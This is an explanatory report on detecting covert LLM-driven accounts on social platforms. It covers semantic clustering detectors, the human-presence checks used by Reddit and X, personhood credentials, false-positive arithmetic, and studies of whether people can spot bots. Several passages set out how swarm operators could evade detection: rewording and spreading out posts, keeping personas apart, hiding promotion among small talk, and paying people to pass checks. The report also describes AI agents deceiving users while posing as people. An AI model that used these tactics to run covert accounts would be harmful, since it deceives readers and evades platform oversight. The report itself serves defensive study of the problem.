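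Real grassroots campaigns, like swarms of AI agents, come in bursts and repeat shared arguments, and operators may train their agents to copy the statistical patterns of such campaigns. If they succeed, a detection threshold low enough to catch the swarm would also catch the real campaign.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested detectors by inserting LLM-written campaigns into their Telegram data, so that they knew which messages belonged to each campaign. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or similar timing failed once a campaign reworded its messages, spread them out or left out links. They then tried a detector that compares meaning, using a language model to convert each message into a list of numbers. Messages with similar meanings get similar numbers, even in different languages. This detector found "loud" campaigns, including some that had been translated, but missed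 the quiet ones.

They also built a simulated version of the Telegram network, in which language models ran the channels. Every detector failed in this simulation because the background messages were about 40 times as similar to each other as real ones, so the campaigns no longer stood out. Schroeder and colleagues also recommend testing detectors against simulated swarms, but if the simulated background messages are too similar, a detector may fail the test and still work on a real platform.

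To test whether AI agents that work together develop telltale patterns on their own, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network of 50 agents. Ten were told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users. In the first condition, the ten knew their goal but not who their teammates were. In the second, they knew both. In the third, they met every five rounds to review results and propose strategies, and another agent listed the most popular proposals.

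As the campaign became more organised, its ten agents followed and replied to each other more, their posts became more similar in meaning, and they increasingly reposted the same material. Telling the agents who their teammates were had almost as much effect as the strategy meetings. Nobody had instructed them to behave this way, and researchers have found the same patterns in campaigns run by people.

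This is mildly encouraging for platforms, because agents that help each other may leave traces even if no operator scripts their cooperation. But the ten agents had no instructions to hide, and they made up a fifth of the network, a far larger share than 200 accounts among a million. The researchers also already knew which agents belonged to the campaign, so they measured how coordinated a known group was, not whether a detector could find an unknown one. An operator who noticed the pattern could keep the personas from interacting.

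The purpose of a campaign is harder to hide than its wording. The 200 product accounts can write differently, post at different hours and ignore each other, but they have to recommend the same shoe. Suppose 100 genuine customers among a million users also recommend it in the same month. A detector that compares meaning would find 300 accounts, a third of them genuine customers. The platform could narrow these to accounts that registered in the same few weeks and have posted only replies. That might still catch all 200 product accounts, and if one genuine customer in 50 fits the description, it would wrongly include only two customers.

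The operator could respond by mentioning the shoe in just one reply out of ten and filling the rest with small talk. That might make the campaign less conspicuous, but it would also cut the recommendations from 2,000 a day to 200. An operator who has no common message to spread, or who runs only one account, doesn't face this trade-off. The Zurich accounts, for example, each argued against whatever opinion somebody had posted, so a search for similar messages would have found little.

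A cluster doesn't show that a language model is involved either. Paid workers who recommend the same shoe would also form a cluster, and a running club whose members all joined to discuss a race might too. A platform may be willing to remove paid workers along with bots, but it has to distinguish both from the club. In the Telegram test, the meaning-based detector's false alarms also fell unevenly across political perspectives. A platform that suspended whole clusters based on this detector could silence genuine supporters of one side more often than those of the other.

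## What changes when a suspicious account must prove that a human is present?

Suppose X finds 300 accounts that recommend the same running shoe and can't tell the 200 automated ones from the 100 genuine customers. It could require each account to pass a human-presence check, which tests whether a person is there. Websites have long used CAPTCHAs for this, puzzles such as reading distorted letters. But *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that AI systems can now solve many CAPTCHAs, and that bots can send the rest to people who solve them for a fraction of a cent each. Newer checks therefore require a fingerprint, a face scan or proof of identity.

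### How Reddit and X check accounts

On 25 March 2026 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that Reddit would ask some accounts to confirm that a person was behind them. The checks apply to accounts that show signs of automation, such as unusually rapid posting or technical anomalies, according to TechSpot. Huffman included AI "web agents". According to Social Media Today, he said the checks would be rare and that Reddit might restrict accounts that couldn't pass. For now, users pass with a passkey or with Face ID, Apple's face recognition, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

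X introduced its own "liveness checks" in October 2026. It may require one when its systems flag an account for "unusual or automated-looking activity", a phrase quoted in MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). Users can record a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint reader. X also plans to test a check in which users wave a hand at the camera, according to Hutchinson's *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (2026). An account that fails presumably risks suspension, which Bier threatened in February for accounts with no human tapping on the screen.

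Both companies check only accounts that already look suspicious. The 200 product accounts, which each post ten replies a day, might never be checked. The checks therefore don't replace the detection methods in the earlier sections. They do let a platform act on weaker evidence, because a real person who is suspected can pass the check and keep using the account.

Neither company appears to have published results. Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, but PPC Land (2026) notes that these removals long predate the announcement, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the checks. More useful figures would be how many accounts passed and how many of those Reddit later found to be automated. The number of failures would be harder to interpret, because an account that doesn't respond may be run by a bot or by someone who refuses a face scan.

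### What a check can establish

Huffman has described two different purposes for the checks. In the announcement, he said he wanted to confirm that there was a person behind the account. In an interview quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*, he said he wanted to know whether a human was using Reddit at that moment, "regardless of the tooling you're using". All 200 product accounts would meet the first standard, because the same person is behind every one of them.

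A platform might want to know whether someone touched the device, whether a live face was on camera, whether the account is its owner's only one, or whether that person wrote the post, and the common checks differ in which of these they test.

| Check | Someone touched this device | A live face was on camera | This is one unique person | This person wrote the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey, Face ID or Touch ID | Probably | The platform receives no face | No | No |
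| Selfie video | Someone was probably at the camera | Yes, unless the video is fake | Only if the platform compares faces between accounts | No |
| Government ID | No, unless combined with another check | Only if combined with a selfie | Largely, if the platform rejects repeated identities | No |
| World ID or personhood credential | Depends on how the holder unlocks it | Depends on the issuer's checks | Yes, within the limits of each issuer | No |

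A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that can replace a password. The user's device creates a separate pair for each account. To check the account, Reddit sends the device a random number, which the device signs only after the user unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face or PIN.

Reddit then knows that someone could probably unlock the device. According to Biometric Update, Reddit acknowledges that passkeys give "no proof of individuality" and show only that "a human probably did something". Each account has its own pair of keys, so websites can't use passkeys to track people from one account to another. For the same reason, one phone could hold passkeys for all 200 product accounts, and Reddit couldn't tell from the keys.

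Face ID has the same weakness. The phone compares the user's face with one its owner has registered and sends the app only the result. X never receives the face, so it can't detect that the same person has passed the check for several accounts.

A selfie video provides more evidence. Software tests whether the face belongs to a living person at the camera and not, for example, to a photograph. *Explaining liveness detection* (Rijo, 2026) describes similar tests for fingers and voices. But Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI could already turn a photograph into a moving video or give someone a different face during a video call. They advised organisations to reconsider how much they trust selfie checks without other supporting evidence. Video generation has improved since then, so that advice is more relevant now.

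X could also look for the same face behind several accounts, but this is difficult on a large platform. If its software wrongly matches two strangers only once in a million comparisons, checking each new face against a million stored ones will produce an average of one false match per person. X would also have to keep biometric data on everyone it checked. And as long as users can choose Face ID instead of a video, an operator can avoid showing X a face. The planned hand-motion test may be less intrusive, as Hutchinson suggests, but it would provide even less evidence that two accounts belong to different people.

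Government ID is better for finding duplicates, because a platform can refuse a second account to the holder of the same passport. However, the platform or its contractor learns who the person is, which is much more than it needs. Fraud is also a problem. Adler and colleagues note that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a supposed driving licence, and that criminals can buy photographs of real people holding their passports. Reddit calls government ID services its least secure, least private and least preferred option, and says it uses them where governments require it, as in the United Kingdom and Australia.

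None of these checks shows who wrote a post. Even a check before every post would show only that a person was present when it was submitted. Reddit doesn't intend the checks to do more, since its CEO, Steve Huffman, accepts that people will use AI to write. A user who has a chatbot correct their grammar should pass, and so should one who pastes in whole paragraphs from ChatGPT.

### One credential per person

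Proof-of-personhood systems try to establish that each user is a different human without revealing who they are. Reddit is considering one called World ID, from Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. Its best-known device, the Orb, scans a person's eyes to check that they have not enrolled before. According to PPC Land, Reddit chief executive Steve Huffman cited World ID as a way to verify users without a name, a government document or a central database.

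The personhood credentials that Adler and colleagues proposed are a more general version that doesn't have to use biometrics. They rely on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or break modern cryptography.

1. **Enrolment.** An issuer, such as a government or a private organisation, checks that the applicant is a person who doesn't already have a credential from it. A state might offer one to every holder of a tax number, for example.
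2. **Use.** When the holder joins a website, her device sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows she has a valid credential without revealing which one. The website also receives a pseudonym that is specific to that site. If she tries to register there again, the website can recognise that someone has already used the credential and refuse.

The credential gives a person a different pseudonym on each website, so two sites can't use it to discover that she belongs to both. This is meant to hold even if the websites and the issuer combine their records. A website can therefore count people without identifying them, and it can stop someone it has banned from opening another account with the same credential.

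People can also use the credential to vouch for AI agents they use honestly. The woman whose agent congratulates a friend on X could attach her credential to show that a real person had authorised it, without giving her name. X could then allow the agent but limit how many each person runs. If she let it send spam, X could suspend her right to use verified agents. An operator with 200 agents and one credential would find it much harder to pretend that they worked for 200 different people.

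### Renting a person

Someone can pass any of these checks and then give a language model control of the account. Adler and colleagues give the example of a person who verifies a dating profile and then has an AI agent use it to deceive other users. They argue that the damage is limited, because a scammer with one profile will find fewer victims than one with many. They concede that websites would still need to look for signs of automation after the check, such as activity at all hours.

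An operator can also pay other people to pass the check, or buy accounts that have already passed. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a website lets people verify unlimited accounts with one credential. Workers at these farms would verify accounts and hand them over to bots, much as people already solve CAPTCHAs for bots.

Related markets already exist. Adler and colleagues cite one estimate that the underground trade in account registrations was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022, a range so wide that the trade's true size is largely unknown. They also cite a report on accounts in West Africa that posed as American to influence US politics, so operators have long been able to hire people for this kind of work. A phone farm could supply the taps for a passkey or Touch ID.

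Published prices for a rented face or a verified identity are harder to find than the price of a phone check, which the Cambridge team put at about ten cents for X. A person's identity should cost more if each website accepts it only once. But someone who doesn't want an X account loses little by selling the right to open one, and could also sell the right to open an account on another website.

### What 200 accounts would cost

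Some assumed prices help show the difference between requiring a tap and requiring a unique person. Suppose the operator pays workers $15 an hour, a tap takes 20 seconds, a selfie video takes a minute, and a person charges $20 to verify one account with a credential. The last two columns spread these costs over ten replies a day.

| What each account needs | Cost for 200 accounts | Cost per reply if accounts last 30 days | Cost per reply if accounts last 3 days |
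|---|---|---|---|
| A tap on a phone | $17 | $0.0003 | $0.003 |
| A selfie video, with repeated faces allowed | $50 | $0.0008 | $0.008 |
| A different person | $4,000 | $0.07 | $0.67 |

Requiring a tap would hardly affect even an operator who earns only one cent per reply. Requiring a different person for each account would make that operator's business unprofitable, whether accounts lasted three days or a month. An operator who earns ten cents per reply could still afford the requirement if accounts lasted a month, but not if they lasted three days. These results depend heavily on the $20 price of a credential. If people sold their credentials for $2, the cost would fall to seven cents per reply even for accounts that lasted three days, and the operator who earns ten cents could continue.

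The number of available people matters as much as the price. If accounts last three days, the operator has to replace about 67 a day. One worker can provide 67 taps in 22 minutes each day. But if each person is limited to one account and bans apply to the credential, the operator needs 67 new people every day, or more than 24,000 a year. It is difficult to recruit that many people quietly, and any of them could report the operator.

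Adler and colleagues don't propose quite so strict a limit. They want several competing issuers, so that no single organisation decides who counts as a person online, and each person could get one credential from each. A website might also allow several accounts per credential, for people who want to keep parts of their lives separate. The smallest number of people an operator needs is then

people needed = accounts ÷ (issuers × accounts per credential)

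With four issuers and three accounts per credential, each person could verify 12 accounts, so 17 people could verify all 200. That is far fewer than 200 people, but the operator still could not run the network alone. The limit also depends on every issuer being honest and careful. If one issuer sold fake credentials for profit, an operator could use them to verify all 200 accounts until websites stopped accepting them.

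These calculations are for a platform where every account needs a credential, but Reddit and X check only suspicious accounts. If X flagged a quarter of the 200 accounts, the operator would need at most 50 people for the first round of checks.

### Checking again

If a platform checks an account only once, the owner can pass the check and then sell the account. Adler and colleagues therefore want credentials to expire, or holders to authenticate again at regular intervals. For example, a holder might have to show that she still has the passport she used to enrol.

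How much weekly checks add to the operator's costs depends on whether the platform can tell that the same person has returned. One worker could do a weekly tap for all 200 accounts in just over an hour. If X required a weekly selfie and compared it with the first one, the operator would need the original 200 people every week. Paying each person a dollar per selfie would add about 1.4 cents to the cost of every reply. Someone who had bought an account would need the seller to return for each selfie.

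This comparison is also much more reliable than a search for duplicates, because X would compare each face with one stored image instead of a million. But X would have to keep that image, or trust the user's phone to do the comparison.

Unpredictable timing would make the checks even more expensive for the operator. A few workers could answer them all in one shift if they arrived on Sunday evening, but if they could arrive at any hour and X blocked new posts until somebody answered, the operator would have to keep people on call or let accounts stop posting. The checks would also burden honest users, some of whom would be travelling or have a broken camera. Adler and colleagues warn that frequent authentication could frustrate people who are less comfortable with technology, including older adults.

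In the extreme case, X could require a tap for every reply. That would end fully automatic posting, and the tapping would take the operator's workers about as long as submitting the replies by hand. But if the workers tapped without reading the replies, a language model would still be running the accounts.

### Privacy, access and the power to exclude

Reddit's users have largely chosen a site where they don't need to give their names. Several said they would leave if Reddit required ID verification, whatever the technical safeguards, according to PPC Land. Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* quotes a post by Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian, who agreed that something had to be done about bots but didn't know how to sell face-scanning to users.

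Reddit leaves the checking to outside services. Help Net Security reports that Reddit promises these services will not reveal a user's real identity to it or learn the user's Reddit username or activity. Personhood credentials would make it mathematically difficult to connect the records, so users wouldn't have to rely on a company's promise. But websites could still track people through their browsers. Adler and colleagues also warn that a dishonest website could trick people into uploading their passports by falsely telling them they had to renew a credential.

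A critic of an authoritarian government may stop posting if she thinks the state can identify her through her credential, even if it can't. The government could also refuse her a credential or control access to the equipment needed to enrol. Adler and colleagues hope that a choice of issuers would reduce these risks, but it would help little if her government blocks every issuer except its own.

Many people would struggle to get a credential. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and about 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions, according to World Bank estimates that Adler and colleagues cite. They suggest that issuers could rely on biometrics or on people vouching for one another, and that websites could make credentials optional. Optional credentials would preserve access for people without them, but the 200 product accounts could also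 stay unverified. If readers began to distrust every unverified account, the operator and a refugee without papers would both lose some influence.

A person who can't use their hands may be unable to wave at a camera to prove they are human, and not everyone owns a phone with a fingerprint reader. Offering several methods lets more people pass, but it also lets the operator of an AI-run account choose the cheapest one.

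The organisations that issue credentials would also gain power over who can take part. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, published software and democratic oversight. They warn that some existing systems are tied to cryptocurrencies, which complicates the issuer's motives. Some governments restricted data collection by Worldcoin, the project behind World ID, and have since lifted some of the restrictions. Adler and Hitzig both worked at OpenAI when they published the proposal, and Altman has an interest in both OpenAI and World ID, but the proposal doesn't endorse any system.

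Platforms would also gain power, because their bans would be harder to escape. Reddit plans to use comments that call an account a bot as one of its signals, and some users fear that opponents could exploit this to force checks on people with unpopular views. One Reddit user said Instagram had mistaken her for a bot and closed her account. She said she sent videos of herself, but Instagram did not restore the account and she found no human to appeal to. She can still open another account with a new phone number, but she could not do so if Instagram accepted only one credential per person and had banned hers.

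## How well do the combined defences work, and how many real people do they catch?

The woman who lost her Instagram account was a false positive. The number of false positives depends on how often a detector errs and how rare bots are. When bots are rare, even a fairly accurate detector flags more real people than bots, which statisticians call the base-rate problem.

### One detector among 100 million accounts

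Suppose a platform about the size of Reddit, which had 121.4 million daily users at the end of 2025 according to PPC Land, has 100 million accounts. Its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If 5% of the accounts are bots, the detector flags 4.5 million of the 5 million bots and 950,000 of the 95 million people, so about 83% of the flagged accounts are bots.

Now suppose the platform is looking only for 100,000 covert LLM-driven accounts, and people run the other 99.9 million. The same detector flags 90,000 of the LLM-driven accounts and 999,000 people, and its precision falls to about 8%. In general,

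precision = *r* × *b* ÷ (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

where *r* is the recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the share of accounts that are LLM-driven. When *b* is this small, *f* matters far more than *r*. Perfect recall would raise the precision only to 9%, while a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

A platform would lose nearly a million users if it suspended every flagged account, so it asks the account holders to complete a human-presence check instead, as X has done with suspicious accounts since October. Suppose 95% of the flagged people complete the check, as do the operators of half the flagged LLM-driven accounts, and the platform removes the accounts whose holders don't.

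| | LLM-driven accounts | People's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| On the platform | 100,000 | 99,900,000 |
| Flagged | 90,000 | 999,000 |
| Removed after the check | 45,000 | 49,950 |
| Remaining | 55,000 | 99,850,050 |

The check reduces the number of people who lose their accounts by a factor of 20. The platform still removes slightly more people than bots, and more than half of the bots remain. Of the remaining bots, 45,000 have passed a test, which may make them look more trustworthy.

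All these inputs are assumptions. Detectors often score better on research datasets, but no platform has published its error rates, and nobody knows how many covert LLM-driven accounts any platform has. The share of operators who complete the check is especially uncertain, because tapping a phone takes so little effort. If operators completed it for 90% of the flagged accounts, the platform would remove only 9,000 bots and the same 49,950 people.

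The calculation also covers only one round. If the platform repeated the round every month and wrongly flagged different people each time, about 600,000 people would lose their accounts within a year. If it wrongly flagged the same people each time, fewer would lose their accounts, but those who kept them would have to prove every month that they were human.

A platform can improve these odds by looking where bots are common. Among the 300 accounts that recommend the same running shoe, 200 are automated, so the same detector would flag 180 bots and one genuine customer. This works only if the detector relies on evidence other than the shoe recommendation, such as device signals. Bots may already be common in some parts of X. *80% of Crypto Is Bots* (Okoth, 2026) reports that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, has said bots drive 80% of activity about cryptocurrency. If so, high precision should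 be easy to achieve there, yet Bier also said that no existing technology can fix the spam replies.

### What removal counts leave out

Platforms publish how many accounts they remove, but seldom publish their error rates. Reddit's 100,000 removals a day come to 36.5 million a year. On 9 April 2026, Bier said X was suspending 208 bots a minute, according to Social Media Today, which is about 300,000 a day. These figures don't show how many bots the companies missed or how many of the suspended accounts belonged to people. The platform in the example could announce that it had removed 94,950 bots, even though more than half of those accounts belonged to people.

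Removals can also rise without any fall in the number of active bots. If the operator of the 200 product accounts loses each one after three days and replaces it, X can count more than 24,000 removals a year while readers see as many product replies as before. Replacements can be very cheap. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) found fake X and Instagram accounts on sale for about one euro cent each. That is less than the ten cents the Cambridge index gives for a phone check on either platform, so sellers may reuse phone numbers or sell accounts that never passed one.

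Even one company's counts are hard to compare. X told the UK Parliament that it had suspended about 800 million accounts for manipulation and spam in 2024, according to Roboin's *[April 2026] A ban wave is occurring on X* (2026). That averages more than 1,500 a minute, seven times the rate that Bier announced during the April purge. The figures probably count different things, since X is unlikely to have been seven times as strict in 2024. The 2024 figure may include accounts that X stopped soon after registration. At the April rate, X would have suspended 42,000 accounts, the number of chatbot accounts in its July sweep, in less than three and a half hours.

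Twitter was already carrying out large purges in 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that it had suspended nearly 70 million accounts in May and June of that year, when it had 336 million monthly users.

If a platform had reviewers examine a random sample of accounts to estimate how many covert LLM-driven ones it had missed, their mistakes could inflate the estimate. If one account in 1,000 is covertly run by an LLM, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten. Reviewers who mistook only 1% of people for bots would wrongly flag about 100 more, making the problem look about ten times as large as it is.

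### People whom X suspended by mistake

In March 2026 many users complained that X had suspended them for "inauthentic behaviors" although they had only scrolled, liked and reposted. Bier then said that a bug in a new spam filter had falsely flagged some accounts for roughly 12 hours and that X had reinstated 99% of those affected, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb (2026).

That is a good recovery rate for one known fault, but reports of Bier's explanation don't include the total number of people flagged. If the filter had flagged 100,000 people, the remaining 1% would be 1,000. The rate also covers only mistakes that X had recognised. Complaints had been building for days, so a 12-hour bug may not explain them all. One user said X had suspended an account with 249,000 followers more than four months earlier. Others said X rejected their appeals within seconds, or emailed them that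 their account was restored when they still could not use it.

A larger wave began around 3 April. WIRED's *X's Big Bot Purge Wiped Out a Lot of People's Secret Porn Feeds* describes people who lost private second accounts. Justin Diego, a celebrity news influencer, had opened one in 2024 to follow adult performers anonymously. He liked and bookmarked their posts but never posted. Another user lost a six-year-old account. X did not answer WIRED's repeated questions about the purge, so the number of people affected is unknown.

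A person in this position can only appeal, because X forbids suspended users to open a new account to get around the suspension, as Roboin warned readers in *X may continue its ban wave* (2026). X has not published how many people appeal, how many succeed or how long they wait. Figures exist for some other companies' mistakes. Washenko (2026) reported in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* that a fault at the chat service Discord may have caused around 8,200 wrongful bans.

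Diego's account shows why quiet users are at risk. The cheapest bots exist to like, follow and repost for paying customers, so they too have few posts and no personal details. Other groups are exposed for different reasons:

- People who post heavily can exceed a limit that a platform has set with scripts in mind.
- Newcomers have little history and few followers.
- Users of speech recognition and other assistive software can resemble AI agents.
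- Volunteer moderators often automate repetitive tasks. PPC Land notes that a Reddit moderator who runs such a script could get the label for automated accounts even if they write every comment in an ordinary browser.

The reports from X support the concern about quiet accounts. The concern about the other groups is an inference from how detectors work, because no platform has published its error rates by type of user.

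The two stages can also compound the harm, because people who are more likely to be flagged may be less able to pass the check. Suppose the detector flags 10% of the people who use a certain kind of assistive software, and 80% of those flagged pass the check. Then 2% of the group lose their accounts, which is 40 times the 0.05% rate in the main example.

### Buying fake engagement to see what survives

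Outsiders can measure part of what platforms miss by buying fake activity themselves. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, has done this since 2019, buying likes, comments, shares, views and followers from commercial sellers. In the latest round, from September to November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues set up 28 accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and bought engagement for them. For a few hundred euros, they received over 100,000 interactions from 30,011 fake accounts. They then counted how many of those accounts were gone after five weeks and how much of the engagement was still visible after four weeks.

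| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement still online |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 83% or 68% |

(The study gives two different figures for the engagement left on TikTok.)

The average removal rate rose from 13% in 2024 to 50.4% in 2025, the highest so far. The average gives each platform equal weight, and without VKontakte, a Russian network, it would be 43%. Sellers also delivered more slowly, with 76.5% of orders arriving within three days in 2025, down from about 96% in 2024. The researchers take the slowdown as a sign of better detection.

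Removing a fake account does not necessarily remove its engagement, so the posts it promoted can still look popular to readers. VKontakte removed nearly all of the fake accounts but left 70% of their engagement in place, and Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts but none of the engagement.

Reports from users achieved little. After five weeks the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, and five days later no platform had removed more than a quarter of them. X had removed 2.5%. It had already found most of the fake accounts itself, so those left to report were presumably ones its systems had classified as genuine. TikTok removed the fake activity only on the posts that the researchers pointed out.

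The study is valuable because the researchers knew which accounts were fake, so its removal rates measure recall. It does not measure false positives, and X may have caught 82% of the fake accounts with the same strictness that led to Diego losing his account.

The results also don't carry over directly to LLM-driven accounts. Most of the 30,011 accounts were crude bots that sell likes to anyone, and they leave many traces because they serve many customers. Cyabra, which sells tools for detecting fake accounts, compared older and recent bots for the study and found that the recent ones post less, vary their language and comment under the posts of journalists and influencers instead of boosting each other. If Cyabra is right, platforms probably catch a smaller share of the newer bots.

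The researchers' own accounts come a little closer. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote posts for an invented persona, and software published them on all the platforms without further human involvement. Within two months, Bluesky had removed all the researchers' posting accounts and X had removed two of four, both citing inauthentic behaviour. But these accounts had also received thousands of purchased interactions, which the product accounts would not need.

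### Digg's two months

Digg, a site where users submit links and vote on them, was a rival of Reddit in the 2000s. Its founder, Kevin Rose, helped relaunch it in January 2026. To deal with bots, Digg would combine several weaker signals rather than make everyone prove their identity, according to an interview with Rose that Slashdot relays. It might use zero-knowledge proofs to verify people, draw on signals from their phones, or require members of a forum about a product to prove that they owned it.

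On 13 March Digg laid off most of its staff and closed the site. In *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), chief executive Justin Mezzell wrote that spammers had arrived within hours of the launch, after noticing that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and "industry-standard external vendors". "None of it was enough," he wrote, because Digg could no longer trust that its votes and comments were real.

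Mezzell did not name the vendors or say what their products checked. He also did not mention the zero-knowledge proofs or the proof of ownership, so it is unclear whether Digg ever used them. Digg's closure is therefore evidence against ordinary commercial bot detection on a new site, but not against the stronger checks Rose described.

Digg said in the same statement that it had also underestimated how attached people were to existing communities, and Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) reports both reasons. A company closing a product may prefer to blame an attack rather than a lack of interest. Digg published no count of the bots it missed, and many of the bots it encountered may have been simple scripts that posted links.

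Still, a new site is unusually vulnerable to bots. Every account is new, so account age cannot separate bots from people, and the site has few past bans to train a detector on. Bots can also make up a larger share of a small site's accounts. If 20,000 bots join a site with 50 million users, most people will never meet one, but on a site with 50,000 users they would make up more than a quarter of accounts and could determine which links reach the front page.

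### Can users spot the bots?

Reddit wants to use readers' suspicions as one of its signals, but an experiment at the University of Notre Dame suggests that readers are not good at telling LLM-driven accounts from people. The researchers ran their own Mastodon server, where people and bots discussed world politics in three rounds of four days each. The bots ran on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and each had one of ten personas. Participants knew that bots were present and had to identify them afterwards. They were wrong 58% of the time, according to the university's *AI Among Us*, and the model behind a bot made little difference.

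The test was small and in some ways unfair to the participants. *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), a follow-up study, reports that the 36 people also had to play personas, following instructions in the same style as the bots' prompts. This probably made them harder to recognise as human. However, the bots wrote 2,566 of the 3,025 responses, an average of about 86 per bot and 13 per person, so participants could have used volume alone as a clue.

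A larger experiment used newer AI agents and let people behave naturally. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people into groups of three to solve a problem, discuss an ethical dilemma or write a story by text chat. In some groups, one or two of the three members were unannounced AI agents. Afterwards, participants judged whether each teammate was a human or an AI, or said they were unsure.

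Participants called the AI agents AI in 31.7% of cases and called real people AI in 27.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who knew more about AI did no better. Many relied on clues such as fast, fluent or script-like replies, which had little to do with who was really an AI. Software could classify the teammates accurately from the same messages, so the conversations did contain useful clues. A platform might therefore detect AI accounts that its users miss, although the software had the advantage of training on conversations in which the researchers had already identified the participants.

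People do somewhat better in other settings. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants asked to identify a human Reddit conversation failed in 39% of cases. Those who explained how they spotted the AI versions often said the writing was too polite and formal and lacked slang. An operator can instruct a model to write more rudely, so these clues may not last. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils tried to find the AI players in a live game and did clearly better than three language models that read the transcripts. But players of such a game expect impostors and question each other, which someone scrolling through replies about running shoes probably doesn't do.

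Readers may also have little reason to report a bot they enjoy talking to. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) reports a four-day experiment in which 221 students held online discussions, some with AI agents and some without. Without AI agents, 63% of participants received no reply to what they wrote, compared with 21% to 27% when agents took part.

The base rate makes such reports even less useful. If readers judged all 100 million accounts in the earlier example as accurately as participants in Yan and colleagues' study judged their teammates, they would flag about 31,700 of the 100,000 LLM-driven accounts and nearly 28 million people. About one in 870 flagged accounts would be LLM-driven, compared with one in 1,000 accounts picked at random.
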